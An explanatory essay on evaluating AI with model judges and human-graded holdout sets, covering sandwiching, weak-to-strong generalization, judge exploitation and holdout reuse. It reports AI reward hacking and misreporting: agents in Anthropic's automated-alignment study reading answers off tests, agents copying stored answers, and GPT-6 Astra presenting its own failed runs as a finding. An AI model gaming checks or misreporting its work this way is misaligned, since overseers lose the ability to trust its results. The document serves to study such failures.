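The shop's support lead can grade a few hundred replies in each round, which is enough to decide when to stop. Researchers who study how to supervise capable AI need many more expert verdicts. To measure how much worse a cheap judge is than an expert, they have to train one model on the cheap judge's scores and another on the expert's. The run with expert scores alone can use about 100,000 graded outputs, which at ten minutes each would take one expert more than eight years of full-time work. Researchers therefore often have a strong model grade in the expert's place. Within the experiment that model is an oracle, because its verdicts define success and nobody checks them.

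### Sandwiching and the performance gap recovered

Much of this research uses a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The model sits between non-experts, who can't reliably evaluate its work, and experts, who can. The non-experts supervise the model using the technique under test, and the experts then grade the result. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes success as measured by the gap between the results of non-expert and expert supervision. The non-experts represent people who will one day supervise AI more capable than they are, and the experts make it possible to check now whether the technique worked.

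In an early test, Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people answered questions from MMLU and a timed reading test with the help of an unreliable chat assistant. They did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they did without it. Later studies often used models in place of people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used both human and model judges, describes plain model judges as the conventional approach in earlier oversight work.

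Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the non-experts with weak models. They trained strong models on the weak models' labels and measured the result with the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (performance under weak supervision − weak performance) / (strong ceiling − weak performance)

Weak performance is how well the weak supervisor does the task, and the strong ceiling is how well the strong model does it after training on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and the strong model reaches 75% after training on the weak labels, it has recovered half of the gap. When a model of roughly GPT-2's ability supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. Burns and colleagues valued being able to run experiments quickly without human participants, but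 warned that weak models may make different errors than human supervisors would. They scored their results against existing labels, so a model replaced only the non-expert supervisors.

### A study in which a model plays the expert

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, also used a strong model in place of human experts. They wanted to know how few expert grades a developer needs to train a model on tasks with no checkable answer.

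In one experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to write 1,000-word short stories, with 500 topics for training and 150 for evaluation. Claude Opus 4.1 served as the expert, critiquing each story and scoring it out of 100. In the other experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan the best first experiment for a proposed project in AI alignment research, with about 300 proposals for training and 60 for testing. Claude Opus 4.5 served as the expert. In both experiments, the weak judge was the same model as the one being trained.

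To find the ceiling, Ye and Benton trained each model directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 graded outputs. The average score rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They measured the gap from the model's score before training to this ceiling, whereas the formula of Burns and colleagues starts from the weak judge's performance.

Training on the weak judge's scores instead recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for plans, or about 3 and 7 points. The expert's score then fell within a few hundred training steps. These percentages come from the last checkpoint before the fall. Ye and Benton found it by checking the expert's score every 50 to 100 steps, so a developer with only the weak judge would not have known when to stop.

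In the improved methods, the model trains against the weak judge for a while, the expert critiques some of the model's latest outputs, and the researchers use those critiques to update the judge. The cycle then repeats. They tried updating the judge by adding the expert's guidance to its prompt, as a rubric or as examples, and by fine-tuning it on the critiques.

| What set the reward | Stories: gap recovered | Research plans: gap recovered |
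|---|---|---|
| Weak judge with the expert's prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Weak judge with rubrics drawn from expert critiques | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Weak judge fine-tuned on fewer expert critiques | about 80% | 100% |
| Weak judge fine-tuned on more expert critiques | 100% | 100% |

The rubrics needed about 50 times fewer expert grades than the ceiling run for stories and 30 times fewer for plans. But most of those grades were used to detect the decline and choose between prompts, and for plans the rubrics did no better than the original prompt. Updating the rubrics after the first round added little. Fine-tuning was more effective. It recovered about 80% of the gap for stories with up to 20 times fewer grades and the whole gap with 3 times fewer, while for plans it recovered the whole gap with 10 times fewer.

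When a weak judge was fine-tuned only on the expert's numerical scores, the expert's score fell within 200 steps in every round. A judge trained on the full critiques held up much longer. Ye and Benton also restarted training from the original Qwen model with judges from different rounds. Judges updated on later stories could recover the whole gap, but the judge trained only on the original model's stories could not. This is one more reason to re-validate a judge as the system changes.

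### What the recovered percentage leaves open

The study is good evidence of how a weak judge's scores diverge from those of a fixed, stronger judge. The expert's prompt and model stayed the same throughout each experiment, so its scores fell because the outputs changed. Random variation in grading is also a minor problem. Repeated grades of the same story had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points, but averaging over 150 stories would reduce that noise to about 0.4 points.

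Some kinds of judge bias don't affect the percentage. If every score from Opus is off by the same amount, the error cancels in the subtractions, and if Opus halves every true difference, the factor of one half cancels in the division. Results like these can therefore correctly show which training method works better even when the scores are wrong.

The bias doesn't cancel if it grows during training, and the ceiling run directly rewards whatever Opus scores highly. Suppose Opus overrates a certain kind of ending, so that its scores rise by 39 points when human readers' scores would rise by 10. A model trained on a fine-tuned weak judge could learn the same endings and reach the same score. The table would still show 100%, but about three quarters of the gain would appear only in Opus's scores. Ye and Benton found that training beyond the ceiling made the outputs lose their variety, and they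 chose the stopping point by hand based on how much variety had been lost. The ceiling therefore depends partly on the researchers' judgment and isn't the best the model could do for a reader.

The experiment on research plans used Haiku and Opus, which come from the same company. Their shared preferences could help explain why the weak judge recovered 39% of the gap in that experiment and only 8% with Qwen. Haiku is also more capable than Qwen, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

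Ye and Benton call their setup a scaled-down analogy and acknowledge its main limitation, that a model expert "is a simplification compared to actual expert preferences". They studied two tasks and ran each method only once or twice.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, also trained a model to write research plans, but they had human experts evaluate the result. During training, a frozen copy of the model graded the plans without expert supervision. For the final evaluation, machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans and preferred the trained model's for 70% of research goals. For medical research and for new preprints from other fields, the evidence of improvement still comes from a panel of models.

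The 225 hours of expert reading can't establish that the plans experts preferred would produce better research, since nobody carried them out. Expert preferences can differ greatly from actual results. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 experts predicted the winners of A/B tests, in which a company shows visitors two versions of a page and measures which does better. The experts agreed with each other well beyond chance but were right only 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote got 24 of 50 tests right. They shared mistaken ideas about what works, so a model that matched them perfectly would predict the winners no better than a coin toss.

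### When a larger model decides what counts as cheating

Studies of how training exploits judges' errors also use a stronger model to judge whether the trained system has really improved, as Gao and colleagues did with a gold standard produced by a model. If the stronger model has exploitable errors of its own, the study needs a more reliable judge to check it.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Under the simplest reward, which depended mainly on whether the model refused, the arbiter, Qwen3-VL-235B, classified 42.6% of the smallest model's answers as exploiting the reward. The share fell to 25.5% under a second reward that also gave credit for words that appeared in a reference answer.

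The arbiter is a larger model from the same family as the model it graded. Qwen3.5-397B labelled how risky each question was and wrote the reference answers for training. The reward used the risk labels, and the arbiter's input included them. If a label wrongly marks a harmless photograph as risky, training rewards the model for refusing, and the arbiter may count the refusal as correct. The arbiter also compared each answer with a reference, so some of the drop from 42.6% to 25.5% may come from the model learning to write like the references.

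In a second experiment, with questions about charts, Qwen3-VL-235B supplied part of the reward by checking whether answers matched the image. The rate of exploitation fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. On the safety questions, a check that only looked for keywords had raised it from 25.5% to 27.7%. Yao and colleagues conclude that rewarding visual evidence helps only if the checker is reliable. That is plausible, but the two experiments also used different tasks, so the checker may not explain the difference. Qwen3-VL-235B also appears to have measured the result for charts, so a system that had only learned to give answers that model accepts would have shown the same improvement.

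Some of Yao and colleagues' evidence doesn't depend on the arbiter, Qwen3-VL-235B. In a stress test, they gave a large reward for one exact refusal sentence, and a program can count how often a model produces it. The exploitation rates do depend on the arbiter, and they acknowledge that its biases may affect them. Checking the arbiter against a still larger model wouldn't solve this, because the larger model could have biases of its own. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compares candidate judges for a dental hygiene coach. It acknowledges that its comparisons cannot establish whether any judge is correct, and describes plans to bring in a human expert.

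A partial solution is to look at how the arbiter's score changes during training rather than at its level. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model every 20 steps. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. If Sonnet were too strict by a fixed amount, all its scores would be lower, but that wouldn't make them decline after the peak.

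Yang, Guo and colleagues point out that this argument fails if Sonnet's own errors change as the trained model changes. For example, if the answers grow longer and Sonnet penalizes length more than doctors do, its score would fall even if doctors saw no decline. The researchers therefore also looked at the answers and found they had become more uniform and template-like. This evidence is stronger than either judge's score alone, but having doctors grade answers from before and after the peak would be a more direct test.

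### How much a human check can establish

Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three models to measure exploitation of weaker judges, and they compared the panel with human experts. Medical and science experts supplied about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels in each field. They scored the models against these labels using macro-F1, which calculates separate scores for passes and fails, each reflecting both missed cases and false alarms, and averages the two. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. GPT-4o-mini, the weak training judge, scored 76.3 on medicine and 74.5 on science.

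GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training judge, scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel's scores. The human labels are therefore a reason to trust the panel over GPT-4o-mini, but give little reason to trust it over GPT-OSS-120B when the two disagree. The graded answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from the models being trained, so the check can't show whether the panel stays accurate on answers that training has shaped to exploit a judge's weaknesses.

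*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) used GEPA to rewrite a model's instructions so that it scored higher on flawed rewards. The study then tested whether the new instructions openly describe the exploit more often than the written reasoning of a model trained on the same rewards does. GPT-5 judged whether each text described the exploit. To check the study's judges, two annotators labelled 120 of the judged cases without seeing the judges' answers. The judges matched the annotators on 88% of labels, and the annotators matched each other on 93%.

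The 120 decisions cover eight combinations of judge and task, with 15 items each. For reasoning on a word puzzle, the judge and both annotators agreed that none of the 15 texts described the exploit. The 95% confidence interval for this perfect agreement is still 80% to 100%, and the judge's true-positive rate can't be estimated because the sample contained no positive cases. In another combination, a judge matched one annotator on 12 of 15 items and the other on 10. The 95% confidence interval for 12 of 15 is 55% to 93%.

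Fifteen items can expose a badly broken judge or a rubric that people read differently. They can't separate a good judge from a mediocre one, or show that a judge makes the same errors on both methods in a comparison. Biddulph and Carroll tested this last point another way, by replacing GPT-5 with Claude Opus 5 on 500 optimised prompts and 500 samples of reasoning. This changed 4.2% of the labels for prompts and 18.0% for reasoning. Most of the changes were to a label that the exploit was described, so the rate of such labels rose by 3 percentage points for prompts and 10 for reasoning. In these samples, changing the judge therefore narrows the difference between the two methods by about 7 points.

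Some tasks need a larger human sample because experts disagree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of research reports. The model judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The judge matched the majority on 8 of the 10 pairs, but with so few pairs, a judge that is right about half the time could plausibly get the same result.

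### Reference answers written by a model

A model-written answer key can do more damage than a lenient judge, because it penalises correct answers. Suppose the shop asks a strong model to write the reference replies for 100 test conversations, and it gets 10 wrong by counting the 30-day return period from the order date instead of the delivery date. Two assistants do equally well on the other 90, but only the first understands the delivery rule:

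| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct replies where the reference is correct (90 conversations) | 87 | 87 |
| Correct replies where the reference is wrong (10 conversations) | 9 | 1 |
| Replies that repeat the reference's mistake | 0 | 8 |
| True score | 96% | 88% |
| Score against the references | 87% | 95% |

Where the answer key is wrong, Assistant A loses nine marks for correct answers and Assistant B gains eight for repeating the key's errors. A perfect assistant would score 90%. As systems approach or overtake the model that wrote the key, real improvements can therefore lower their scores. Training on that model's replies is also more likely to produce an assistant like B, so the key favours systems that imitate the model.

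Extra information helps a model write better grading references but does not make them reliable. Goel, Hazra and colleagues had Llama 4 Maverick read published papers, extract a research goal from each, and write criteria for grading plans to meet that goal. The model in training saw only the goal. Claude 4 Sonnet then selected ten criteria per goal. Human experts approved 84% of the criteria they checked, so a typical plan would be graded on one or two criteria that the experts did not endorse. The answer key for Wahi's code benchmark, which was partly labelled by a model, could contain similar errors.

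People can find many such mistakes by re-checking the questions on which a strong system disagrees with the key. This would catch the nine that Assistant A got right, but not an error that the system shares with the key. Unless they also re-check a random sample of the questions on which the system and the key agree, the corrections will favour that system.

### When the results should carry over to people

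Using a model as the expert is easiest to justify when researchers want to compare training methods. The model can grade every version under the same instructions, and another team can repeat the experiment for as long as the model remains available. Even a model expert can be too expensive to use continuously. Yang, Guo and colleagues used Sonnet only for periodic checks because it costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. Most of these studies would not have been feasible with human grading at that scale. The finding that a weak judge trained on critiques remains useful for longer than one trained on scores is valuable even if the exact percentages would differ with human experts.

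Results obtained with a model expert apply to human experts only if the model ranks the outputs roughly as people would, including outputs from late in training, though its scores can differ from theirs. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025), models and 12 crop scientists scored successive versions of advice for rice farmers. The models' scores were 1.4 to 2.3 points higher than the scientists' on every criterion, but they mostly agreed with the scientists' on how the 11 versions ranked and when quality peaked. The study recommends using people's scores from a pilot to select the model judges, letting those judges decide when to stop revising, and sending the chosen version back to experts.

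The stand-in should also differ from the weak judge in the way a person would. Two language models may both overrate answers with confident prose or false citations that an expert would notice. A weak judge trained to match a model expert would then seem safer than one trained to match a person. Using unrelated model families reduces this risk but can't remove it. The arbiter also shouldn't supply rewards, labels or reference answers, which models did supply in the study by Yao and colleagues.

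Researchers can also overfit to the expert by trying many methods and publishing the one it scores highest. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the true labels many times during development, but they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of that process. A study that uses a model as the expert can also hold out some tasks, and it can add human grades at the end. For the story experiment, 200 blind comparisons between the untrained model and the fully trained one would take readers about 33 hours at ten minutes each and give a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. This sample is too small to estimate the gap recovered precisely, but it would show whether readers prefer the stories that Opus scored 39 points higher.

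## Building a human-verified holdout set and keeping it independent

The shop's developer has chosen a version of the assistant and wants to publish a figure for how good it is. The developer has already used both the judge's scores and the support lead's grades during development, so the figure has to come from a holdout set of fresh conversations, which people grade without using the judge.

### From a written claim to a single score

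A testable claim specifies which conversations count and who judges them, which "the assistant is accurate" does not. An example is that an experienced support lead, with the returns policy and the order record in front of her, would pass at least 75% of the assistant's replies to refund requests made in June. The developer writes down the claim and a rule for missing or cut-off replies before anyone grades a reply, because afterwards it is too easy to justify leaving out awkward cases.

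The developer then draws June conversations at random and runs the final version of the assistant on them. A set of difficult cases would make a better stress test, but it would give a worse estimate of how often the assistant succeeds in ordinary use. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 European professionals wrote 413 business problems from their own experience. They had to rewrite each problem until Claude Haiku 4.5 met no more than 60% of the problem's checklist, as graded by a Gemini model, which took about 30 attempts on average. A score on this test therefore isn't a pass rate for the questions executives ordinarily ask.

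A human grade applies only to the reply that was graded. An answer key for a multiple-choice test can be used to grade any future system, but each new version of a support assistant writes new replies, which a person has to read and grade. The developer can reuse the same conversations and rubric each time.

The graders need to know the returns policy well. They should not see the judge's verdict, the name of the system or each other's grades. Two people grade every reply, and a third settles the cases where they differ, also without seeing the judge's verdict. Dropping those cases would inflate the assistant's pass rate, since people tend to disagree about the doubtful replies. Suppose the two graders agree on 255 of 300 replies and pass 200 of those 255, or 78%. If the third person passes 15 of the other 45, the pass rate for the full set is 72%.

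Before grading starts, the developer freezes the conversations, the rubric, the rule for settling disagreements and the code that computes the score. Someone outside the development team keeps the files where neither people nor programs on the team can reach them, because the agents in Wahi's report copied stored answers. The team then receives a single score, with no second attempt. If the score is below 75%, the developer reports that. The team may then open the set and learn from the failures, but it needs new conversations to support its next claim.

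### How many cases it takes

For a true pass rate b and a 95% margin of error m, the number of cases is roughly:

n = 1.96² × b(1 − b) / m²

If the pass rate is 70%, estimating it with a margin of 5 points takes 323 cases, and a margin of 3 points takes 897. If two people each spend three minutes on a reply, grading takes about 32 hours for the smaller set and 90 for the larger. With 19 cases, the number held out from Wahi's largest set, the margin is about 21 points, so if the measured rate is 70%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

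The formula assumes that the cases are independent. They are not if 300 replies come from 60 customers with five conversations each, and one customer's conversations tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.3 within customers, the 300 replies provide about as much information as 136 independent ones, and the margin grows from 5.2 to 7.7 points. Sampling only one conversation per customer avoids this.

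Comparing two versions takes fewer conversations when both answer the same ones. Suppose the new version passes 74% and the old one 70%. If each answers a separate set of 300 conversations, the margin of error on the difference is 7.2 points. If both answer the same 300 and their verdicts differ on 12% of them, the margin is 3.9 points, just small enough to detect the 4-point gain. In *EuroExec*, where six models answered the same questions, a sample of 100 was typically enough to separate each model from the next at the 1% significance level. A developer's last two prompts will usually be much closer in performance than models from different companies, so separating them will usually take a larger sample.

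Measuring rare harms requires a far larger holdout set. If the graders find no harmful reply among 300, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which for a busy shop may mean several harmed customers a day.

### How reuse wears a holdout out

These margins apply to a set that the developer uses once. To see what reuse costs, it helps to start from a guarantee that holds for any pass rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that a score on n independent cases is off by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²). For k systems, the chance that at least one score is that far off is at most k times as large, which is called the union bound. Setting the total to 5% gives:

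ε = √( ln(2k / 0.05) / 2n )

With 300 cases, the error is under 7.8 points for one system and under 11.8 points for all of 100 systems at once, if the developer chose them all before seeing any scores. So scoring many systems this way raises the limit on the error surprisingly little.

In a development loop, each score influences what the developer builds next, so the bound has to cover every system the developer might have built after any possible sequence of scores. If the keeper of the holdout set reveals only whether each version beat the last one, there are 1,023 systems the developer could have built over ten versions, and the bound widens to 13.3 points. For 100 versions, it widens to 35 points. If the keeper reveals exact scores, ten versions are enough to widen it to 30 points.

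Those are worst cases, and sensible changes to a prompt will usually overfit much less. But a developer can produce a large error without cheating, just by following the evidence at each step. For example, a developer might have 300 yes-or-no questions about whether a customer is due a refund, and 101 systems that answer by tossing a coin. The developer keeps each system that scores above 50%, reverses the answers of each that scores below, and takes a majority vote of all 101. The combined system scores about 68% on those 300 questions and 50% on any others.

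*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to answer many such questions from one holdout set. The method compares a system's score on the development data with its score on the holdout. If the two are close, it reports only the development score, so the developer learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they are far apart, it reports the holdout score with random noise added. The holdout therefore loses its independence mainly when the developer has overfitted. But the noise must be much smaller than the improvements the developer cares about, which requires more cases than most teams can grade by hand. A team with 900 conversations would do better to split them into three sealed sets of 300 and use each set once.

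Reading the failed cases makes a holdout set less independent faster than seeing only the score does. A developer who reads 15 failed conversations and adds a rule to the prompt for each can raise the score on a 300-case set by 5 points without improving the responses for any other customer.

Lee and Kahng (2026) argue in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* that developers should develop test data and prompts together, because the separation between them is left over from a time when changing a model was slow. In their system, a developer marks a wrong output and explains why it is wrong. The system then generates similar cases for the developer to label, and these enlarge the test set and guide the next prompt. In a study with 16 people, the system produced larger test sets, more specific prompts and behaviour closer to what participants intended than a baseline tool did.

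Adding noticed failures to a growing test set is a good way to build an assistant, and the set also catches old mistakes that come back. But every case in it has helped shape the prompt, so a high score shows only that the assistant now handles failures somebody has already noticed. The shop can use the growing set for daily work and a sealed set for the published score, as long as no conversation moves from the growing set to the sealed one.

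### A locked set whose graders had seen the judge's verdict

A holdout set can lose its independence from the judge even if the developer locks it perfectly. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera et al., 2026) tested whether models treat the same alleged crime differently when two countries swap roles. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.5, rates the inconsistency between the two answers from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions, such as loaded language and assignment of blame.

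The judge's developers used labels from an earlier study in which 20 annotators had each reviewed ten pairs of answers. They revised the judge's prompt on 20 pairs, in at most two rounds, and kept another 179 locked until the prompt was final, then scored those once. This protects the result from overfitting to the labels, and few other developers of judges are as careful.

The annotators, however, saw the scores of an earlier version of the Claude judge and marked each as right, wrong or unsure, instead of grading from scratch. They accepted 80.6% of 1,000 scores. Abboud and colleagues therefore ran a separate study in which two new annotators scored 50 pairs without seeing any model's verdict. They gave exactly the same score as each other 66% of the time, and the same score as Claude about 45% of the time. The 80.6% and 45% aren't directly comparable, because half of the 50 pairs were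 ones on which two judges disagreed most, and accepting a score is easier than choosing the same one independently. Still, the difference suggests that people will accept a reasonable-looking score they wouldn't have given themselves.

The table compares Claude and a second judge, GLM-4.7, using weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

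| Human labels | Claude Opus 4.5 | GLM-4.7 | Annotators with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 179 locked pairs, earlier verdict visible | 0.74 | 0.64 | Not measured |
| 25 random pairs, blind | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| All 50 pairs, blind | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

Claude leads GLM-4.7 by 0.10 on the locked pairs but by only 0.03 on the random blind ones. This difference would be expected if the locked labels were biased towards Claude, as they might be because most of them began as a Claude judge's scores. Twenty-five pairs are too few to tell, because the 95% interval for Claude's 0.69 runs from 0.34 to 0.81.

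Abboud and colleagues point to another sign of this. On the 132 locked labels that annotators had corrected, GLM-4.7 agreed with people slightly more than Claude did (0.38 against 0.33). But that comparison is unfair to Claude because it includes only labels that an earlier Claude judge got wrong. So the 179 pairs can show that tuning the prompt didn't overfit, but not how well Claude agrees with people who have formed their own view. The researchers recognised this, so they used the locked labels only to tune and select judges and relied on the blind study for validation.

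The blind annotators were Master's students specialising in language processing, not international lawyers. They could check whether the judge applied the rubric as a careful reader would, but they were less able to spot a legal distinction that justified different treatment.

The earlier labels would have stayed independent if graders had entered their scores before seeing the judge's verdict. Graders can still revise a score after seeing the verdict, as long as the software stores both versions. The initial scores form the holdout, and the revisions show how far graders move towards the judge.

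### When people are the weaker graders

*EuroExec* provides some support for the view that a strong model, which can read every policy and doesn't get tired, is more trustworthy than human graders. Its AI judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, predicted an expert's ranking of six models better than another expert did. Two experts graded each answer in several ways, including a ranking of the models, a checklist and a rubric with scores from 1 to 5, in a project that took more than 4,000 hours. The experts' rankings on a question were only loosely related, with a Kendall correlation between 0.34 and 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The AI judge's correlation with individual experts was 0.47 to 0.51.

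Arnal and colleagues dismiss this as an artefact of the judge's more spread-out scores. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because Kendall's correlation uses only the order of the scores. More likely, the judge varies less from question to question than a single person does. Averaging over 413 questions removes most of that variation from the experts' grades too, which reveals a different weakness of the judge.

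| Model | Checklist met, experts | Checklist met, AI judge | Judge minus experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 61.9% | 61.0% | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4% | 51.1% | −7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.5% | 47.1% | −4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.5% | 39.9% | −7.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.9% | 34.5% | −8.4 |
| Mistral Large | 37.8% | 27.2% | −10.6 |

The judge ranked the models in the same order as the experts, but it made Fable's lead over GPT-5.5 look almost three times as large, at 9.9 points instead of 3.5. A company deciding whether the better model is worth a higher price needs to know the size of the gap, and only the experts' grades showed that. The study tested a single judge, so other judges may not exaggerate gaps in the same way.

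Experts on the human panel also answered 33 of the problems themselves. Their answers met the study's passing standard 92.4% of the time, compared with 56.9% for the best model on the full set. Some of that difference may come from the study's design, because the experts had written the problems they answered and the checklists for them.

More basically, the sceptic overlooks that a holdout's graders can be less accurate than the judge, as long as their mistakes are unrelated to what development has optimised. Suppose 80% of the old assistant's replies are good. The new version is no better, but half of its bad replies cite a policy section that doesn't exist. The judge always passes these replies and grades about 95% of the others correctly. The support lead grades about 85% of each kind of reply correctly.

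| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| Judge's score | 77% | 86.5% |
| Support lead's score | 71% | 71% |
| Replies the judge grades correctly | 95% | 85.5% |
| Replies the support lead grades correctly | 85% | 85% |

The support lead makes more mistakes than the judge on both versions, yet she correctly reports no improvement, while the judge reports a gain of 9.5 points. However, her mistakes would make a real ten-point gain look like seven, so she would need more cases to detect it.

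This works only if false citations don't impress her too. In the main experiment of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. This happened in both the control group and the group that used a special checking procedure. A grader who looks up a policy to confirm a confident reply may make the same mistake.

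Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show that a simple procedure helps people supervise AI. They suggest that participants often gave their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model when they didn't. That strategy gives good results when the model is usually right, but it catches none of the model's errors on questions the person can't answer. The study's null results cover only simple procedures, so they don't show that human oversight can't work.

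The developer can test the shop's graders for this by mixing in replies with known errors, such as a refund promised on day 40 with a convincing explanation, and counting how many the graders catch. If they catch 34 of 40, their true-negative rate on such errors is 85%, with a 95% interval from 71% to 93%. It also helps if graders work out what the customer is entitled to before they read the assistant's reply. The developer should compare the graders, like any judge, with a baseline that passes every reply.

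Some disagreement remains even among careful experts. Concrete criteria reduce it. In *EuroExec*, two experts' scores correlated at 0.52 with the checklist and 0.29 with the rubric. If two support leads still differ over whether the 30 days include public holidays, the shop has to decide its policy, because more grading won't help. On questions of taste, such as how warm a refusal should sound, the developer can report the share of graders who approved instead of forcing one verdict.

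### When nobody can grade the whole answer

For some tasks, no available person can tell whether an answer is right. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose that people check specific claims of error instead. One model answers a maths question, and another looks for a mistake that can be checked on its own, such as a counterexample to one step. Deciding whether the counterexample works may take minutes, even if checking the whole proof would take weeks. The answer counts as correct if no such claim is upheld. They ranked eight models this way, and the rankings correlated well with results on conventional benchmarks.

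The method can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right, because an answer that survives may contain a mistake that no critic found. A panel of models votes on each claim, and a person decides only when the panel is split, so if all the models share a misconception, the claim never reaches a person who could correct it. Marro and colleagues add that the approach suits fields where errors have short, checkable proofs, which rules out much subjective work.

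If a computer can check the answer, the developer may not need a human grader. A proof assistant, for example, verifies every step of a formal proof, however long. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, because a correct proof of the wrong statement is of little use.

Checking code by running it leaves a similar gap between what the computer checks and what people want. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and it counts a model's patch (a proposed code change) as correct if it passes the project's tests. The evaluation group METR examined this standard in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them, and decided whether they would accept each one. They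 also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so their decisions were noisy or stricter than the original ones. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the test-based scores still averaged about 24 points higher than the maintainers', and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Their reasons included that the code was poor, that it broke other parts of the program and, in some cases, that it didn't fix the problem.

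The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The 68% comes from 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, and the published margins don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers also knew that the patches had passed automated tests, which may have made them more lenient. On the other hand, the models had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after feedback. The most recent model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures may not hold for current models.

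Real outcomes are the remaining substitute, and the developer has to choose them as carefully as a rubric. The customer whose headphones are 40 days old will be delighted with a promised refund, so the shop's worst mistake would raise its satisfaction ratings. The number of promised refunds that staff later have to refuse is a better measure. To compare two versions, the developer has to assign customers to them at random. Otherwise a quiet month or a change in the products on sale could look like an improvement.

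### Gains that shrank on new tasks

Testing a result on new cases of the same kind shows whether it was luck. People who want to use the result often care more about whether it holds on new kinds of task, which requires a separate test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that searched for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. They could submit each idea to a server, which returned the share of the performance gap that the idea recovered. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days by tuning earlier methods. After five further days and 800 combined hours of work, the automated researchers reached 0.97 on chat tasks.

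The 0.97 is a development score because the search tested each idea and kept the best result. The researchers then applied the two best methods to data the agents had not seen.

| Test | Best method | Second-best method |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Coding | 0.47 | Worse than no gain |
| Training Claude Sonnet 4 at production scale | No significant improvement | Not tested |

On maths the best method held up almost completely. On coding it lost half its score but still did twice as well as the human baseline. Overfitting doesn't explain all of these drops, because a method can really work on chat and still suit code poorly. The production result is also weak evidence of failure, since Anthropic tried one idea and scored it in a simple way. But a reader who had seen only the 0.97 score would have expected much better results.

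People also had to read the agents' methods, because they could not have detected some shortcuts from the scores alone. On maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it without consulting the weak teacher. On a coding task, another agent ran the code against tests and read off the answers. The researchers disqualified these entries.

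Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared models on work done by its own staff. In the October 2026 round, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would still have rejected or revised every one of those outputs if a human had produced it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A grader who checked only for clear findings might have given it credit.

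Epoch also tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. A high rank on that index therefore didn't mean a model could do the work unaided.

In the October round, Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt. That makes sense for finding out what Epoch can't yet automate, but removing tasks that models pass lowers the average score and makes the results harder to compare with earlier rounds. A developer who retires easy cases from a holdout should do so before scoring the next system and also report the score on the original set.

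## Correcting and reporting scores that come from a judge

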